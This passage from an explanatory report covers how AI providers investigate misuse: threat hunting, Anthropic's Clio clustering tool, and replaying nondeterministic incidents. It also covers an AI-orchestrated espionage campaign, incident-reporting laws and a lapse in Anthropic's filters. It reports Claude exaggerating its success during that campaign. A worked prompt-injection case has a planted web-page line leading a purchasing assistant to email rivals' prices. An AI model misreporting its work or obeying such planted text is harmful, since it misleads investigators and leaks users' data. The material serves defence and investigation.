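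Governments and cloud companies have some of the missing evidence. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The US government planned to share information with AI companies, including the tactics used in distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Sharing information between providers works best once one of them has recognised an attack. That provider can then send the others a list of internet addresses or the wording of a repeated prompt, and tell them when it blocked the accounts, so that they can look for a sudden rise in similar traffic. If the provider is mistaken, several companies may close an innocent customer's accounts.

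An attack spread across several providers may go unreported because no single provider has enough evidence. To find it, providers would have to pool requests that look only slightly suspicious, most of which come from innocent people. Each provider would then be giving competitors some of its customers' text, or data derived from it, before anyone had a good reason to suspect those customers.

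## How do investigators find misuse that no alarm has caught?

A company can search its records for harmful activity that no alarm has flagged, which security teams call threat hunting. After OpenAI warned that banned users were returning to its platform, Anthropic investigated political posting in Kenya and found someone using Claude to write tweets in batches of exactly 50. The user wanted the tweets to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic banned the account and built an automated check for the same behaviour.

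### From a lead to a new check

A hunt tends to go through the same cycle:

1. An investigator starts with a lead, such as a tip, a guess about what an attacker might do, or an odd group of similar conversations.
2. They search the stored records for activity that fits the lead.
3. They widen the search from one account to others that share its payment card, internet address or prompts.
4. They look for evidence that confirms or rules out misuse, often outside the company's own records.
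5. They ban accounts, warn victims and tell other companies.
6. They turn what they learned into an automated check, so that nobody has to find the same thing by hand again.

A good lead helps because misuse is more common among the records it points to. For the provider with 10 million conversations a day, only about one alert in 1,100 was true. If a tip narrows the search to 2,000 conversations, of which 20 are harmful, the same monitor flags 18 of those and about 20 harmless ones, so nearly half its alerts are true. But this search can't find the other 80 of that day's 100 harmful conversations.

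A lead can come from outside the AI company's records. On 11 September 2025, a group of supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The sites shared hosting, which let Anthropic's investigators connect about 70 of them to a single Claude account. They traced the operation to a French advertising agency. Most of the account's requests were to write or rewrite news stories in a fixed format, which an honest publisher might also want, so the evidence on the public web was very important.

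Organisations that use AI can hunt for misuse too, often starting from a hypothesis. Raae_ and Chavarria suspect that employees paste confidential material into outside AI services. Their search lists computers on which a browser or Office program contacted an AI service within four hours of someone creating, copying or changing a file that looked sensitive. Someone who edits the payroll in the morning and asks a chatbot for a recipe at lunch would match, so a match is only a reason to look further. Raae_ and Chavarria recommend turning the search into a scheduled detection because the behaviour is likely to recur. Before doing so, a team should count how many innocent matches a typical week produces.

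Even a well-aimed search finds a lot of innocent activity. Anthropic examined 30 days of use linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

### How Clio finds patterns nobody predicted

Tips and hypotheses help only with misuse that somebody already suspects. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a tool of that name, which Anthropic built to show how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in six steps:

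1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question such as "What task does the user want done?", leaving out private details. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, and software groups similar ones by a method called k-means. It picks a set number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
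3. Software discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A language model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Software arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

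The analyst can also colour a map of the groups by other measures, such as how often Claude refused. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that price covering 10 million a day would cost about $4,900 daily. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right broad category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. That is good evidence that it can sort conversations by topic, but not that it can recognise misuse, which is a different task.

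When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. This makes sense because three accounts working together may be exactly what an investigator wants to find. But it means the Clio paper's privacy test, which found no private data in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations, doesn't cover these safety runs. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) also questions the privacy of ordinary runs, studying how someone could extract private information from Clio's output.

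Clio led Anthropic to several groups of accounts that broke its rules. In one group, many accounts were used to ask for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators reviewed the accounts and concluded that they were being used together to produce spam. Another group was used for sexually explicit role-play with the same elaborate prompt, and a third was used to resell access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these operations used formats that a simple text search would have missed.

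The tool is also useful when a company doesn't know what to expect. Anthropic ran it after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaign work that its policy bans, such as writing campaign material.

Clio can also reveal faults in existing alarms. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). Where they differed, the classifiers had raised false alarms about résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.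 The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so this comparison can't reveal misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed.

Clio can't determine intent, because it summarises what people ask for, not what they do with the answers. A group of requests about search-engine keywords could include some from spammers and some from honest shopkeepers. Clio is also poor at finding rare events, since a single extreme request doesn't form a group. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic doesn't use the groups to ban anyone automatically.

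### Summarising long agent runs

One sentence is too short to describe the work of an agent that runs for days. In hierarchical summarisation, software cuts the agent's trace into pieces, a language model summarises each piece, and the model then summarises those summaries.

Suppose a run has 2,000 steps of 1,000 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. If the software cuts it into 100 pieces and the model writes a 200-token summary of each, the summaries total 20,000 tokens, which the model can condense to a page. An analyst reads the page, opens the summaries behind anything odd, and then checks the original steps. The model reads about 2.02 million tokens in this process, while a judge that reread the whole history after each step would read about 2 billion.

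Summarizing in layers works best when the harm comes from a combination of steps. One piece might contain a network scan, another a series of password tests and another a large download, and the top-level summary would show all three in order. However, each layer drops details, and the decisive detail may be a single line, like address A in the invoice theft. The summary may also repeat the user's cover story and describe a break-in as a security test for a client. A team can reduce both problems by having the model list targets, recipients and actions separately from the user's stated purpose.

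### The espionage campaign of 2025

In 2025, hackers used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations, helped by falsely claiming to work for security companies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people approved the main steps.

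Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, when its sustained activity set off an alarm of some kind. The attacks were already under way by then, and investigators needed ten days to map the operation. They banned accounts as they found them and notified victims.

At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second, which showed that this wasn't a person asking for advice. Claude also read much more data than it wrote, which indicated that it was analysing stolen information.

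Confirming the damage was harder than reading the trace, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its success. It reported stealing passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. An investigator who believed these reports would have counted too many victims. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It didn't publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't work out how long the campaign went unnoticed.

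### What gave other operations away

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more examples. The table shows how four investigations began and what is known about how long the activity had lasted.

| Operation | What prompted or guided the investigation | What investigators found | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites | Near-identical articles within three minutes | About 70 sites linked to one account | At least 11 weeks passed between those articles and the ban |
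| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research group | An account producing daily material for a local station | Not given |
| Russian drone swarm software | An internal search for weapons development | Nine linked accounts, eight used only for ordinary freelance work | At most three and a half months |
| Research on the chikungunya virus | A classifier blocked a grant application | A platform giving dozens of scientists covert access to AI models | Not given |

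The durations for the news sites and the drone software are only limits, calculated from dates in the report, which covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic may have acted much sooner in the drone case.

The drone case shows why investigators need to look at links between accounts. Eight of the nine accounts would have seemed harmless if investigators had reviewed only their conversations. Their link to the ninth showed that they belonged to the same team, but a link alone is weak evidence of guilt, since freelancers often share equipment and customers.

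In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked requests about making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Reviewers looked further because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found that the platform's developers had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them, which the reviewers would have missed if they had stopped at the block.

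Even a full investigation didn't settle what the research was for. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the virus into a weapon. He considered a military institution's involvement worrying in itself. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biology cases because publicity could endanger the working scientists involved.

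Banning the accounts that an investigation finds may achieve little. The operator of one platform regained access within days. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system kept working because it runs on local models.

### Office paperwork and outside evidence

Investigators can sometimes recognise an operation more easily from its office paperwork than from its propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees had written much of its published material and apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

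A monitor looking for mass-produced articles could easily have missed this operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that had ChatGPT write and polish work reports, which revealed the precautions the users took to avoid discovery. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers a similar case from earlier in the year, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations.

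The progress reports that operatives write for their superiors are valuable because they describe the purpose of the work, which a single tweet or article doesn't. Investigators could therefore search for reports about fake accounts or placed articles, as well as for the articles themselves. Marketing agencies write similar reports, so a match still needs checking. Operatives also have a reason to exaggerate their results, so an investigator should look for the articles they claim to have placed.

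Google can also draw on evidence from victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines information from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The group found a zero-day exploit, a program that attacks a flaw the software's maker hasn't yet had a chance to fix. Google believes the attacker developed it with AI, and says it was the first such case it had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks discovering it early may have prevented that.

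An AI company that studies only conversations with its own models would miss an exploit written with someone else's model. But investigators may not be able to tell from an exploit alone which model helped write it, or whether any did.

### What separates high-risk hackers from the rest

Investigators also need to decide which cases to pursue first. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to identify the methods used. The study summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

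They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The score adds these parts instead of multiplying them, so a case stays visible even if one part is zero. For example, an experimenter with no bad intentions who gets a model to write a working computer worm might score 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for possible impact. Adding these gives 17, while multiplying them gives 0. The total isn't a prediction that an attack will succeed.

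Most of the hackers used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67 per cent used it to develop malware, and 65 per cent used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others in the same network. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score.

| Feature of the account | Relation to the risk score |
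|---|---|
| Used Claude for lateral movement | Average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts |
| Technical skill | Weak correlation (0.28) |
| Number of techniques | Weak correlation (0.27) |
| Chat, API or coding agent | No clear difference |

The espionage group scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its agents linked many steps into a largely autonomous attack. Ranking accounts by the number of techniques would not have shown this difference.

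The result for lateral movement may be partly circular, because the score includes impact, and hackers who are already moving through a victim's network have probably done some damage. Guru and colleagues dealt with this problem for technical skill by removing skill from the score before measuring the correlation, but they don't report a similar check for lateral movement.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this rise, but note that more hackers were asking for help with work inside a victim's network, which is consistent with a real increase in risk.

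Anthropic expanded its classifiers and activation probes to look for the techniques and behaviours associated with high scores. It is also developing signals for agents that carry out many attack steps on their own, decide where to go next, or use hacking tools through MCP. These checks should help rank suspicious accounts, but the study can't show how many innocent people they would flag, because it included only people who had already lost their accounts. Those flagged could include professional security testers, who also move through networks but have the owner's permission. Anthropic now directs higher-risk work of this kind through a programme that verifies defenders.

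### What the published cases leave out

Companies can report only the misuse they found, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases aren't typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Published cases can show that a certain kind of misuse happens, but readers can't tell from the number of cases how common it is or what share the company catches.

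The reports also give little detail about how investigations start. Of the nine influence operations in the September report, Anthropic found two through outside tips. It credits two others to internal detections and five to internal investigations, mostly without explaining what prompted them. The tips are encouraging evidence that cooperation works, but they also show that Anthropic's own systems hadn't led it to those two operations first.

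Investigators have found some misuse that safeguards missed. In one surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. In another case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, but the safeguards were less reliable once the hacker split the work into smaller tasks. Investigators later discovered these failures, so they don't indicate how many operations remain hidden.

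Outsiders have confirmed parts of the evidence. The journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance company's product in 2023, three years before Anthropic found what appears to be the same company building a similar platform with Claude. Microsoft independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks used by a Russian espionage group. These reports support Anthropic's description of what happened, but many of its claims about who was responsible still depend on private account records. Independent researchers had made a similar complaint about the US claims against Moonshot.

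The November 2025 report included no internet addresses, domain names or similar traces that other companies could search for in their own records. The September 2026 report includes such traces for many of its cases, which makes it more useful to defenders and easier to check.

These reports would be much more informative if companies gave the dates of the first known harmful request, the first alert and the ban for every case. Readers could then see whether detection was getting faster and how much harm happened before the first alert.

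## Why are incidents hard to reproduce, and how are they reconstructed?

After an alarm, a complaint or a hunt turns up a case, investigators have to work out what happened. With conventional software, engineers usually start by repeating the request until the fault recurs. This often fails with a language model, because the same request may get a harmful answer one time and a harmless one the next. LeadDev suggests that managers search their records for faults closed as "could not reproduce", because in an AI system these may be real faults that still occur.

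### Why the same request gives different answers

The most familiar cause is random sampling, which is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Suppose an assistant has just read a stranger's email, and its next step is a harmless summary 99 per cent of the time and a search for invoices 1 per cent of the time. About 99 of every 100 reruns will produce the harmless summary. Each token also becomes part of the context for the next, so one unlikely draw can change the rest of the run.

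A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Even at zero, when the software always takes the most probable token, answers to the same prompt still vary because the probabilities change slightly between runs.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that many engineers were mostly wrong to assume that the order varies because a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once and they finish unpredictably. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives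 the same result to the last digit.

A user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the chip splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes.

Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens and eight said New York City, and more differences followed. When the company replaced the parts of the software sensitive to batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

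Repeating the original request may also fail to reproduce an incident because a web page or the assistant's memory has changed since then.

Finally, the model or its instructions may have changed. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and a builder can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. The serving software also matters. When bugs sent some of Anthropic's traffic to the wrong servers in 2025, a customer's own log would presumably still have shown the usual model name.

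Logging helps with some of these causes much more than others.

| Cause | What a log can do about it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Allow the same draw again, if it holds the settings and the random seed (the number that determines the draws) and the probabilities come out the same |
| Batch size | Very little, unless the server was already running in a repeatable mode |
| Changed context | Remove the problem, if it holds the text itself and not just a link |
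| Changed model or prompt | Show that something changed; a builder can restore its old prompt, but only the provider can restore an old model |

LeadDev also recommends logging the relevance score the search gave each document, which it says teams tend to skip. The scores help an engineer tell whether the search missed the right document or the model failed to use it, and those faults need different fixes.

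### What exact repeatability costs

A server can avoid the batch problem by always splitting its sums the same way, but then it can't use the fastest method for each batch size. In a Thinking Machines test, a small model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers normally, 55 seconds with a first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company had made little effort to speed up the repeatable versions.

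Later measurements vary widely. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this approach could cut a server's output by up to 74 per cent. They propose letting the chip use its fast methods, but processing each prompt on its own and padding each batch to a fixed size while the model writes its answer. In one test, a single generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the older approach and 32.6 with theirs. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one customer's request on a shared server needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to run the slow way. In its example, this cut output by 56 per cent.

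*EigenAI* (2026), by contrast, reports only about 1.8 per cent more delay, using custom code on one generation of Nvidia chips with a fixed set of software. These figures aren't directly comparable, since some measure delay and others total output. But they suggest that repeatability slows a system least when a company controls the whole system, which few users of AI do.

Switching on a repeatable mode doesn't guarantee repeatable results either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. They varied the batch of requests processed together, how the software divided long prompts, and whether it reused work from an earlier request. With a small Llama model, three of the four configurations gave identical results throughout. With a small Gemma model, all four showed differences in every kind of test.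 They counted a difference in any digit of the model's scores, and most such differences would not change a word of the output. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the two programs' ordinary modes.

*DiFR* (2025) notes that exact repetition also requires the same model, software and type of chip, and that real services often mix several. A more basic problem for investigators is that the repeatable mode must already have been on when the incident happened. Turning it on afterwards will produce the same answer every time, but not necessarily the one that caused the incident.

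*LLM-42* suggests that the overhead of repeatable modes may be why companies largely use them for debugging and verification rather than for serving customers. Most investigators will therefore have to repeat a request many times and count how often the behavior recurs.

### How many repeats are enough?

If a behaviour appears with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, that number must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

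*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result needs rounding up.

| How often the behaviour appears | Runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

An engineer who tries three times to reproduce a fault that occurs 1 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of missing it. In one test, eight of 1,000 answers gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as New York City. At that rate, an engineer would need 373 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that wording.

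A team can use the same formula in reverse when testing a fix. If the behaviour doesn't appear in *n* runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*, because at any higher rate *n* clean runs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 clean runs and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The approximation is inaccurate when *n* is very small. The exact bound after a single clean run is 95 per cent, which excludes only rates above that.

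Suppose a planted email hijacks an assistant in 1 per cent of runs, and the builder adds a sentence telling the assistant to ignore instructions in emails. If someone then repeats the request once and gets a good summary, this is little evidence that the fix worked, because the test would have come out clean 99 times in 100 without the new sentence. Even 100 clean tests are weak evidence, because an unrepaired assistant would pass all of them about 37 per cent of the time. After 300 clean tests, the team can be fairly confident that the rate is below the original 1 per cent. Showing a tenfold improvement takes about 3,000. Testing this much is reasonable even for one email, because an attacker who sends it to 2,000 employees would still expect two successes at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

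The runs also have to be independent. A perfectly repeatable server would give the same answer 3,000 times, so the team would learn no more than from one run. Repeatability helps the team see exactly what happened in a single run, but it removes the randomness needed to measure how often something happens. All 3,000 runs also test the same email, so they provide little evidence about attacks that are worded differently.

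### An incident rebuilt from its records

In June 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for investigating activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. It recommends working in the order scope, context, signal. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and through which service. They then work out what the system accessed and whether that was normal. They consider the alerts last, as part of the wider chain of events.

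In a hypothetical case, a sales representative at a furniture supplier calls a customer to say that the customer's AI purchasing assistant has just emailed the supplier the prices of three rival suppliers. Nobody at the customer's company had noticed.

The security team determines the scope by finding the email and tracing it to one buyer's account, a time on Tuesday afternoon and a single run of the assistant. It establishes the context by listing everything the assistant read and did in that run.

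| Step | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request: ask the supplier for a quote on 200 desk chairs | Buyer |
| 2 | Memory loaded: give suppliers the background they need | Buyer, five weeks earlier |
| 3 | Supplier's catalogue page opened; it includes a line telling AI assistants to attach competing quotes | Outside website |
| 4 | Company files searched for "chair quotes"; a spreadsheet of three rivals' prices found | Assistant |
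| 5 | Email sent to the supplier, with the spreadsheet attached | Assistant |

The files the assistant touched help define what the playbook calls the blast radius, meaning how far the damage could extend. Here it is one spreadsheet, but the team should check whether the file had other tabs. According to TechInformed's account of the playbook, Microsoft tells investigators to compare unusual access with their records of which data is sensitive.

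Someone investigating a Copilot incident would have to look in two places to build such a table. According to TechInformed, the playbook states that "audit logs do not store full prompt and response text" and refers investigators to separate tools for that text. The audit log could show that the assistant opened the spreadsheet, but not what the buyer had asked for. Agents that people can use without logging in are even harder to investigate, because there may be no named user to start from.

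The security software had flagged this run as a possible prompt injection, along with 60 others that day, including one that contained a newsletter about prompt injection. The playbook treats such a flag as a potential attack, not a confirmed one. Under the playbook, more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour are also worth checking, but a keen user or an automated process can produce as many. If the team had started with the 61 alerts and no phone call, it might not have reached this one for days.

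Next the team looks for the step where the assistant went beyond the buyer's request. Step 4 is debatable, since an old quote might contain the exact model of chair. Step 5 clearly went beyond the request, because asking for a price doesn't require sending anyone else's price. Whatever led to the attachment must have been in the model or in what it had read by then. The buyer's request, the memory and the catalogue page could all have contributed.

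To separate them, the team replays the run with one element removed at a time. It gives the model the recorded text and replaces the tools with stand-ins that return the logged results and send no real email. The team needs these records because the supplier has since taken the line off its website, so a fresh run would not find it. The team keeps the original temperature and runs each version 300 times.

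| Version | Rivals' prices attached |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 36 of 300 (12 per cent) |
| Without the line on the web page | 0 of 300 |
| Without the memory | 9 of 300 (3 per cent) |
| Without either | 0 of 300 |

The line on the web page appears to be necessary, or nearly so, since the attack's success rate without it is probably below 1 per cent. But the buyer's harmless memory made the attack about four times as likely to work. With only 20 runs of each version, the team could easily have mistaken the memory for the whole explanation, because at a success rate of 3 per cent, the attack would have failed in all 20 runs without the memory more often than not.

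Cutting a passage to test its effect also shortens the text, which may itself change the model's behaviour, so a careful team would replace the passage with a neutral one of similar length. A replay also can't establish anyone's motives. The supplier might say, perhaps truthfully, that a marketing contractor had added the line.

Finally, the team looks for others affected. It searches its stored traces for the wording of the line, not just the web address, in case other suppliers use it too. A copy of the page from ten days before the incident doesn't contain the line, but one from the following day does, which gives the search a starting date. The team finds 41 runs that read the line. Four of them ended with files going to the supplier, including the one leak already known from the phone call.

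### Responding before the cause is known

Leaving the assistant running during this work would be a mistake. Microsoft advises containing the harm first and investigating in parallel, and divides the response into three stages.

In the first hour, responders try to stop the harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. The purchasing company could block the supplier's page and stop the assistant from attaching files to outside email. Before deleting the memory or changing any permissions, it should save a copy of both, because the replays depend on them.

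Over the next 24 hours, the team looks for related cases and widens the protection. There may be thousands of items to check, so Microsoft considers automation essential at this stage. In this case, the automation includes the search that found the other three leaks, and perhaps a filter for similar wording on any supplier's page.

The third stage is a lasting fix, which can take much longer. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs ineffective in the long run because attackers adapt. For the purchasing assistant, a better fix might be to let it attach only files that the buyer has named. That would protect the prices even if the team never determined how much the memory had contributed.

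Stopping the harm within an hour requires a working off switch. LeadDev proposes launching an AI feature only if the person on call can turn off that feature alone, at three in the morning, without releasing new software or waking a colleague. The company should also have practised using the switch. Many companies could turn off an entire product but not a single function, such as sending attachments, and people hesitate to shut down something that hundreds of colleagues are using.

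Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and that the process shouldn't wait for certainty. LeadDev goes further and says that the root cause is often unrecoverable. It would instead judge the response by how long detection and containment took and whether the off switch worked. That seems right for a review meeting, but it would be a pity if teams used it as a reason to skip the replays. In the chair case, replays took little effort and changed the understanding of the incident.

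LeadDev would also ban "we improved the prompt" as the outcome of a review unless it comes with a test that fails before the change and passes after it. For a fault that appears in only some runs, the test has to measure the failure rate over many runs.

After each stage, Microsoft recommends a watch period in which the team keeps testing and monitoring under varied conditions. It doesn't specify how many days this should last, and the number of pages with planted instructions that the assistants open is probably a better measure. A company's assistants that open ten such pages a day would take a month to give the fix 300 chances to fail. If they open none, a month without incidents doesn't show whether the fix works, and the team has to supply its own test pages.

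Long incident responses also strain the responders. When the harmful output is violent or exploitative, someone reviewing hundreds of replays has to read it hundreds of times. Microsoft suggests scheduled breaks and structured handovers, partly because exhausted people make worse decisions.

### Reporting deadlines

Some companies will have to report an incident to the authorities before understanding it themselves. The rules differ in who must report, how soon, and how much explanation they require.

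| Rule | First report | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer may amend its report |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | The developer may amend its report |
| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved |

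The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that train frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report qualifying incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it need not state a cause. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act, requires the same four items.

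New York's deadline is shorter, and the reporting period can also start earlier. The developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't safely wait for replays to confirm its suspicions. Getting records from several companies in three days could be much harder than finding enough computing time, which is unlikely to be an obstacle. If one replay takes two minutes, 3,000 in sequence would take 100 hours, but 50 machines could finish them in two hours.

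California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers:

- access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights without permission, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain specified ways;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
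- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The leaked chair prices fall far short of this, as would most fraud or prompt injection. Even the Binance theft might not qualify. The $6.3 billion loss is large enough, but the law would also require a frontier model to have contributed in one of the specified ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Binance's published findings describe attackers who used an AI tool for one step of their own plan. Even if the theft did qualify, the duty would fall on the model's developer, not Binance.

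Members of the public in California can also report a model's behaviour, though only in the most serious cases. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for the public and developers.

The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while Article 73 covers high-risk systems. Providers of high-risk systems must promptly notify national market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

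The voluntary code of practice in the table sets out how providers of these models can meet their duties. According to BCLP, another law firm, two of the code's shorter deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Article 73 will probably matter little for a while. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but under Article 113 of the amended Act, most of the rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for the other.

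EU reports must also explain more than those in the two US states. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must include details such as the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. These companies must also keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reason is that early signs of an incident are scattered and can easily be lost or overwritten before a provider learns of it.

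Root cause analysis is hard to apply to incidents that have several causes, none of them certain. A developer with results like those from the chair case could still usefully report that the behaviour appeared in 12 per cent of replays with the web page's instruction, in 3 per cent without the stored memory, and in none of 300 without the instruction. A regulator could check those numbers if the developer had kept the page.

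## How does a team know that its monitoring works?

A team can't tell from a lack of alerts whether its monitor has stopped working or there was no misuse to detect. Uptime checks don't help either, because switching off a filter causes no errors and may make the service slightly faster.

### Eleven months without filters

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026). The company's biological-weapons filters had a gap on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges.

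The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says the filters were off because of a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag also switched off the filters' records, so anyone who checked them would have found nothing from the contractors' platforms, just as they would have if all the contractors had behaved well.

There was no strong reason to assume that they had. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many vendors' screening could not have stopped the kind of people the filters are meant to stop. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance testing the models' safeguards.

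Claude Sonnet 5 later reviewed the stored transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 safety tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either peaceful or harmful uses.

Each of the 378 safety tests was also an accidental test of the filters. Testers sent harmful biological requests through the platforms for months, and no filter responded. They may have expected this, since companies often test a model without its outer protections. But comparing their requests with the filters' records would have shown that the filters were off.

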